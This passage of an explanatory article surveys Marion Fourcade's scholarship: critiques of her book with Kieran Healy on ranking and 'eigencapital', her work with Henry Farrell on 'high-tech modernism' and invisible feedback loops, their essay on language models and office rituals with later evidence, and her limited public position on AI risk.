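Viljoen had a more basic difficulty, which was that she couldn't tell what Fourcade and Healy think is wrong. They might object to the inequality, or to the loss of life's spontaneous mess, and a lawyer would need to know which. Racial discrimination by a scoring system is unjust for the same reason as any other racial discrimination, but a dating app that ranks some people as more attractive than others may be unpleasant without being unjust. Fourcade and Healy told Jackson that they had deliberately set moral indignation aside, as they had proposed in 2007, to study how scoring creates ideas of who deserves what. That is a reasonable way to do sociology, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "unbearable".

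Fourcade and Healy have become more pessimistic about politics than they were in their book. Migozzi (2025), in *From the subprime to the premium, from California to fascism?*, asked whether the ordinal society, at least in the United States, was a breeding ground for fascism. He pointed to the combination of personalised news feeds, online followings and enormously rich platform owners. Fourcade and Healy agreed that he was right to ask, and wrote that the future might be darker than they had imagined a year earlier.

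### How new is it?

Chorev argued that if the ordinal society is really new, it should produce new kinds of inequality, yet much of the book discusses how algorithms reproduce the old ones. She thought influencers, who can turn online popularity into money, deserved far more attention than the single mention they get. Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra, writing in the same symposium, argued that the loss of trust in experts began before social media. He dated the break between scientific and political elites in the United States to around 1993, when the government cancelled its giant particle collider.

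Greta Krippner doubted that ranking defines digital society. She preferred another of the book's ideas, "unbundling", which means breaking products, institutions and identities into ever smaller pieces. She noted that unbundling needn't be bad, since the internet has helped people escape rigid gender categories. It also didn't start with computers. The historian Daniel Rodgers described a similar fragmentation of American life without mentioning digital technology.

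Fourcade and Healy answered that scores and categories go together. IQ tests turned a continuous score into the category "gifted" long before the internet. An algorithm may now predict someone's sex or ethnicity from data, or label a would-be immigrant a security risk. They said fragmentation is a step toward ranking. They had made a version of this argument years before in *Categories All the Way Down* (Fourcade and Healy 2017), which described scores and classifications as "dual to one another". So the logic is old. They claim that the amount of data, the speed, and the way scores move between institutions are new, which is a very large difference, but one of degree.

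*The Duality of Categories and Attributes*, published in *Theory and Social Inquiry* in December 2025, continued the argument with Fourcade and Healy's comments on an earlier article by Krippner and Dan Hirschman. Krippner and Hirschman hold that grouping people into categories differs politically from scoring them on many attributes. If an insurer charges all young men more, those men can see what they have in common and protest together. People whose scores come from dozens of separate attributes have no such group to join. This difference would remain even if the two methods produced identical prices, and it supports Fourcade and Healy's view that scoring makes collective action harder.

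### Does the evidence stretch that far?

Most of the book's evidence comes from the United States. Pardo-Guerra asked whether middle-class Mexicans and Brazilians live in an ordinal society too. They use Facebook more than Americans do, and credit scores matter there, but neither country has a direct equivalent of Credit Karma, a service that helps people track and manage their credit. Fourcade and Healy agreed that such variation is important, but said that one book could not cover it adequately. They pointed out that their two main cases, the United States and China, are very different politically.

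Migozzi, one of their critics, found their 2013 concept of "classification situations" very useful for explaining what he saw in South Africa. He went there in 2015 to study housing and segregation, and found that estate agents and bankers kept talking about credit scores. Bad scores were keeping people from owning homes, and the country had treated home ownership as part of making amends for apartheid. The concept has therefore been useful well beyond the American credit market, but no one has yet shown this for the ordinal society as a whole.

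Insurance is a harder case for their argument, though the book often uses it as an example. Insurers advertise prices based on how a customer drives or how much they exercise, but Krippner found that they still mostly set prices by group, such as age, gender and marital status. Fourcade and Healy replied that the law lets insurers keep these categories, which weakens their incentive to change, and that the industry is catching up fast. But if the law can hold back ranking in such a large industry, the spread of ranking depends more on politics than the book's title suggests.

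Reviewers also questioned how much the main concepts explain. Bonnamy and Migozzi noted that Fourcade and Healy use the term "digital capitalism" without defining it. Viljoen found eigencapital useful for describing what individuals gain or lose, but of little help in explaining how firms make money. Tesla, for instance, can use data from its drivers to set their insurance premiums, which involves judging them individually. But it can also pool the data to train self-driving software, a use for which the drivers' ranks don't matter.

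Chorev asked why anyone would want to build a single score for each person, when a bank and a university need to know different things. Fourcade and Healy replied that they had never predicted a single score. They said that many scores coexist, and that a credit score represents eigencapital about as poorly as a single diploma represents cultural capital. Their reply makes the idea more plausible but harder to test. Bonnamy had welcomed eigencapital because, unlike Bourdieu's forms of capital, it is measurable by design. If no single score measures it, researchers will have to show that people who do well on one score tend to do well on others, and that this brings them advantages that income and education don't explain.

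## What has she argued about algorithms and AI, with Henry Farrell and others?

While working with Healy on scores and rankings, Fourcade also wrote with other colleagues about the software that produces them. Much of that software uses machine learning, which derives rules from data instead of having people write them.

### Two papers that prepared the ground

In *Loops, ladders and links* (2020), Fourcade and Fleur Johns, a legal scholar at UNSW Sydney, used examples from social media to describe how people and learning systems shape each other. A child learns how to behave by trying things, copying others and noticing how they react. A machine learning system also improves by taking in examples and feedback. Fourcade and Johns argue that people and social media systems now learn from each other. The feed gets better at holding a user's attention by recording what she clicks, and she learns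 what to post from the likes she gets.

Fourcade and Johns call the resulting appetite "data hunger". The system needs a constant supply of data, so engineers add playful or addictive features to draw out more. Users get into the habit of searching, feel that they ought to do their own research on religion, vaccines or cooking, and begin to look for themselves in the data too. These are the loops of the title. The ladders are the new rankings that come out of them, and the links are the new groups. People who want to climb have to produce more data, which allows finer ranking. Fourcade and Johns think that social life gets worse in the process, and that companies then bring in further systems to judge the groups that the first ones created.

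The argument is mainly theoretical. Plenty of people research vaccines online, but Fourcade and Johns's claim that machine learning has given them a new sense of self is much harder to demonstrate. Diaries and horoscopes also encourage people to look for patterns in their own lives. Fourcade and Johns are more cautious about what computers can do. They declined to say whether recent progress had proved wrong the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued since the 1960s that computers would never acquire the tacit know-how behind human skill.

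In "The Society of Algorithms" (2021), published in the *Annual Review of Sociology*, Fourcade and the information scientist Jenna Burrell mainly argue that a "coding elite" has gained power by controlling digital systems and lives off the work of a badly paid or unpaid "cybertariat", such as the people who label data. They also argue that institutions from courts to hospitals increasingly make decisions by calculating risks, and that the people subject to these decisions have begun to push back.

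In *How is digitization changing work?*, a colleague of Burrell and Fourcade used their article as an example of a common mistake. The colleague agreed that software has changed most jobs, for instance through sensors that measure truck drivers' performance for their bosses. But the colleague complained that social scientists jump from this to the "mostly dystopian conclusion that coders rule us". A programmer at a large company, after all, takes orders. Burrell and Fourcade can reply that their elite includes executives and investors, but then its power seems to come from ownership at least as much as from code.

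### From high modernism to high-tech modernism

Farrell, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, admired Fourcade's work long before they wrote together. In 2009 he wrote about her article on economic sociology on the blog Crooked Timber, a week after publishing a post he called somewhat grumpy. He said her article made some of his points "more temperately, and with proper analysis". In the comments he admitted that her book on economists was still on his shelf to read soon. He was also surprised to hear that she and Healy were planning a book, which came out in 2024.

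Their joint work starts from James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott used the term "high modernism" to describe states' ambition to remake society by simplifying and classifying it from above. A government can't see its people directly, so it relies on categories and statistics, such as the number of unemployed. Scott called this making society "legible". States imposed surnames so that they could tax individuals, and the authorities in nineteenth-century Paris rebuilt the streets to make the city easier to control. Private businesses did the same. In Chicago, grain buyers sorted wheat into standard grades, which let them trade it in bulk. They drew up the grades to benefit themselves at the farmers' expense.

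Farrell (2024), in *High Modernism made our world*, explained that Scott thought this kind of knowledge lacked *metis*, the practical understanding that people gain only through long experience, like a peasant's feel for the land and the weather. Planners who ignored it caused disasters, including Soviet collectivisation. Farrell added that nobody could live a tolerable modern life without the simplifications, a point Scott conceded somewhat grudgingly.

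In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) call the use of machine learning to organise social, economic and political life "high-tech modernism". They argue that it comes from the same impulse to control as high modernism but works differently. They think it partly resembles both bureaucracy and the market.

Like a bureaucracy, a machine learning system puts people into categories. In supervised learning, people first label examples and the system learns to apply the labels to new cases. In unsupervised learning, the system finds clusters in the data. Either way, the categories can be far narrower than "married" or "unemployed". Farrell and Fourcade say that Netflix places each viewer in one of more than 2,000 "microcommunities" and matches them to some of its thousands of subgenres. Each film a viewer chooses can change their classification and could in principle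 create a new category, whereas a nineteenth-century clerk had to wait for a new form to be printed.

Like a market, the system adjusts itself. When wheat runs short, its price goes up, so buyers use less and farmers plant more without anyone planning it. A video platform shows someone a clip, records whether they watch it and changes what it shows them next. But a wheat buyer can see the price and decide how to respond, whereas the viewer can't see what the platform has inferred. The platform's owner also decides what the system should maximise. Social media companies generally choose engagement, which keeps people scrolling past advertisements, while Amazon focuses more on sales. Farrell and Fourcade object that the companies then present the outcome as what people really want.

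Farrell and Fourcade develop the comparison with bureaucracy much further than the comparison with prices. Producers everywhere can learn from a price that something has become scarce, and they don't discuss whether a ranking or a recommendation can work in a similar way. Their stronger point about markets concerns fairness. Bureaucracies treated everyone in a category alike, whereas algorithms rank people against one another, as though anyone who tried hard could do well. Meanwhile, the companies that run the algorithms do their best to avoid competition.

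### Why it is hard to fight a category you can't see

The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that people react to being classified. They may come to fit the label, dispute it or find a way around it, and officials may then change the category. Farrell and Fourcade call this a visible feedback loop. In their account, people under high modernism at least knew what they were complaining about, although democracies often ignored complaints, especially from marginalised groups, and dictatorships punished them.

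In an invisible loop, the system assigns someone to a category, records how they respond and reclassifies them, without them ever finding out. Farrell and Fourcade's main example is American credit. When lenders refused whole neighbourhoods, anyone who looked at a map could see the prejudice, and the residents knew whom to blame. Credit scores removed that shared grievance. Newer systems use much weaker signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone.

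A lender's system might turn down people whose phone batteries are nearly flat. The rejected applicants wouldn't know the reason and would never have thought of themselves as a group, so they would be unlikely to organise a protest. An applicant who found out would need an expert to help her challenge the decision, and even the engineers might not know why battery level predicts repayment.

Farrell and Fourcade took the battery example from Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers*. It describes a Chinese lending app, so it is weak evidence about American banks. American law also requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons, and lets people dispute mistakes in their credit reports. So a government can make part of an invisible loop visible again. But these rights help applicants one at a time and do little to show them what they have in common.

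Farrell and Fourcade see the same problem in knowledge. High modernism gave authority to experts, but now software competes with radiologists and market researchers, while likes and clicks decide what is worth reading. Shoshana Zuboff had warned that platforms manipulate what people want. Whether or not platforms succeed, Farrell and Fourcade worry more that people have come to see the system as an open buffet and think their freedom depends on keeping it that way. They describe a struggle between two elites, the professionals and the coders. They consider neither disinterested, and they don't want simply to restore the old experts.

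### Janeway's response

The same issue of *Dædalus* carried a reply by William Janeway, an investor at Warburg Pincus and an affiliate of Cambridge's economics faculty. In *High-Tech Modernism*, Janeway (2023) called the idea powerful but thought it implicitly described the capitalist West, where decades of neoliberalism had weakened the state. He expected a Chinese or Russian version to look quite different. The *Journal of Economic Sociology* published a Russian translation of Farrell and Fourcade's essay in December 2025, and the Gaidar Institute Press plans to include it in a Russian collection of Fourcade's articles on the digital economy.

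Janeway also thought they should say more about how machine learning fails. A system trained on biased data gives biased results, and he quoted the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, who had called machine learning "money laundering for bias" at the 2016 SASE conference, which Fourcade ran in Berkeley. Janeway added that larger datasets contain more false correlations, and that a pattern means little to someone who doesn't know where the data came from. This matters a great deal to a judge deciding on parole, but less to a lender, who may be content with a correlation as long as it predicts repayment. Janeway's criticism doesn't weaken Farrell and Fourcade's argument, since an error that nobody can see is especially hard to correct.

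The essay leaves a larger gap on work, mentioning only briefly that algorithms help to hire, fire and assess people. Janeway wanted much more on call centres, warehouses and drivers who get their jobs through an app, because these workers experience high-tech modernism every day as insecurity.

Finally, Janeway asked whether society was already fighting back. The economic historian Karl Polanyi had described a "double movement", in which the spread of markets provokes people to demand protection from them. Janeway saw signs of one in the rules Uber and Airbnb had faced, organising by gig workers and the revival of antitrust law. His best example was Lina Khan, whose article criticising Amazon had helped to make her chair of the Federal Trade Commission. He was only half confident, writing that it would "be pretty to think so". Khan left the commission in early 2025, after the presidency changed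 hands. But his examples do show that people can organise against a company without understanding its algorithm, since drivers, for instance, know what they earn.

### Language models and office rituals

Fourcade and Farrell (2024) turned to chatbots in *Large language models will upend human rituals*, a September essay for *The Economist*. The essay begins with an Arthur C. Clarke story about monks who believe that the universe exists so that they can write out all the names of God. They buy a computer to speed up the work, and when it finishes, the stars start to go out.

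Fourcade and Farrell use "rituals" to mean everything from good manners to the annual performance review. Organisations depend on rituals because they let everyone know the rules and see that others know them too. Much of the language used in them is meant to be predictable. When the Republican National Committee asked job applicants whether the 2020 election had been stolen, it wanted a show of loyalty to Donald Trump rather than a thoughtful answer. A large language model, which generates text from patterns in an enormous amount of earlier writing, is very good at producing the expected phrase with small variations.

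In *There's a killer app for Large Language Models*, Farrell (2024) explained where his part of the idea came from. A friend had spent hours writing a sincere diversity statement for work, then asked ChatGPT for one and suspected that the employer would have preferred its blander version. Farrell had also noticed that ChatGPT was good at finding what game theorists call Schelling points. When Thomas Schelling asked his students where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate, they tended to pick Grand Central Station at noon. Rituals need the same kind of obvious answer. Farrell credited Fourcade with the expertise in organisational sociology.

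Her influence is clearest in the essay's use of the term "decoupling", which comes from the 1977 work by Meyer and Rowan that she and Healy had also drawn on. Meyer and Rowan used it to mean the gap between an organisation's official procedures and its actual work. Fourcade and Farrell fear a gap between rituals and knowledge. A peer review or a letter of recommendation is a ceremony, but writing one also requires a person to read the paper or think about the candidate. If a model generates the text, the ceremony can continue without anyone doing that reading or thinking.

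They also fear a loss of trust. An employee may accept a bad evaluation from a manager who worked hard on it, but resent the same words from one who pasted data into ChatGPT. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, was more hopeful, at least about peer review. He cited an experiment in which 82.4% of scientists found AI reviews more useful than at least some of the human reviews they had received. Farrell replied that people accept such judgements partly because they assume that someone took care over them.

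### Has the forecast come true?

People have handed such rituals over to AI. In November 2025 the detection company Pangram Labs analysed the peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, and estimated that AI had written 21% of them in full. Detectors make mistakes, and reviewers in this field probably use AI more than most academics do, so the figure is a poor guide to peer review in general.

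Good evidence supports the fear about sincerity. Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman (2025) had about 1,100 professionals judge a congratulatory message from a supervisor. When they believed the supervisor had used little AI, 83% thought the supervisor sincere, compared with 40% to 52% when they believed the use was heavy. The professionals were reacting to an imagined supervisor, and a real one may have built up some goodwill.

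Evidence from job applications most closely matches what Fourcade and Farrell predicted. In "Making Talk Cheap", Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025) studied the hiring website Freelancer.com. Before language models arrived, employers were willing to pay more for workers who had tailored their application to the job. Afterwards they weren't, presumably because a tailored letter no longer showed that the applicant had made an effort. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. These percentages depend on their model of the market, but the change in what employers would pay for comes from real hiring data.

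The evidence on science is more mixed. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, found that researchers posted more papers after they started using language models. Complex prose used to be a sign of a better paper, but in papers written with AI help it had become a sign of a worse one. This deprives editors of a shortcut for judging quality. The study also found that the models helped non-native English speakers and led authors to a wider range of earlier work.

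An experiment at the same machine learning conference in 2025 suggests that AI need not separate reviewing from thinking. Nitya Thakkar and colleagues offered reviewers AI-generated advice on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, pointing out vague or mistaken comments. Of the reviewers who received it, 27% revised their reviews, and researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. The reviewers still judged the papers themselves. Whether a ritual like peer review loses its substance seems to depend a good deal on whether the model does the reviewing or checks reviews that people have written.

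Fourcade and Farrell wrote that their argument would hold even if the models stopped improving. The models have since improved enormously, which weakens their fear that knowledge will suffer, because a good enough model could find errors that a tired reviewer would miss. Their other fear remains, because an employee still can't tell from a better-written evaluation whether the manager gave them any thought.

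### Her position on AI risk and regulation

AI safety researchers mostly ask whether AI systems will do what people intend, and how to prevent catastrophes if they don't or if someone misuses them. Fourcade usually writes about systems that do what their owners intend, such as a feed that keeps people scrolling. In her 2016 lecture, she used "alignment" to mean designs that bring people into line, whereas AI researchers use it to mean bringing AI into line with people.

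Like AI safety researchers, Farrell and Fourcade worry about systems that maximise something measurable at the expense of what people wanted. Safety researchers tend to look for a better target or a better way of teaching it to the system, while Farrell and Fourcade care more about who chooses the target.

Fourcade has made no known public statement on catastrophic risk from AI or on technical alignment research, and she has not said which AI regulations she would support. In their 2023 essay, she and Farrell describe the European Commission's proposal to require human review of "high risk" algorithms, including those used for credit scoring, policing and public benefits, but they neither endorse nor reject it. She and Healy observe that governments have had little success in curbing technology companies, but this doesn't show which policies she would favor.

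Farrell has gone further with other co-authors. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that people should compare large models with writing, markets and bureaucracies instead of treating them as intelligent agents. They say talk of superintelligent agents distracts from real problems, such as who profits from the models and whether they make culture more uniform. AI systems have since become much better at carrying out long tasks on their own, which makes it harder to separate the technology from the agent. Farrell and Shalizi continue the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they describe language models as a real new force that people have wrapped in "mythic garb".

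Fourcade wrote neither of these pieces, so their dismissal of the debate about superintelligence is not evidence of her own view. She did co-write the *Economist* essay, which calls language models "mindless", but that is a claim about how they work and does not address how dangerous they could become.
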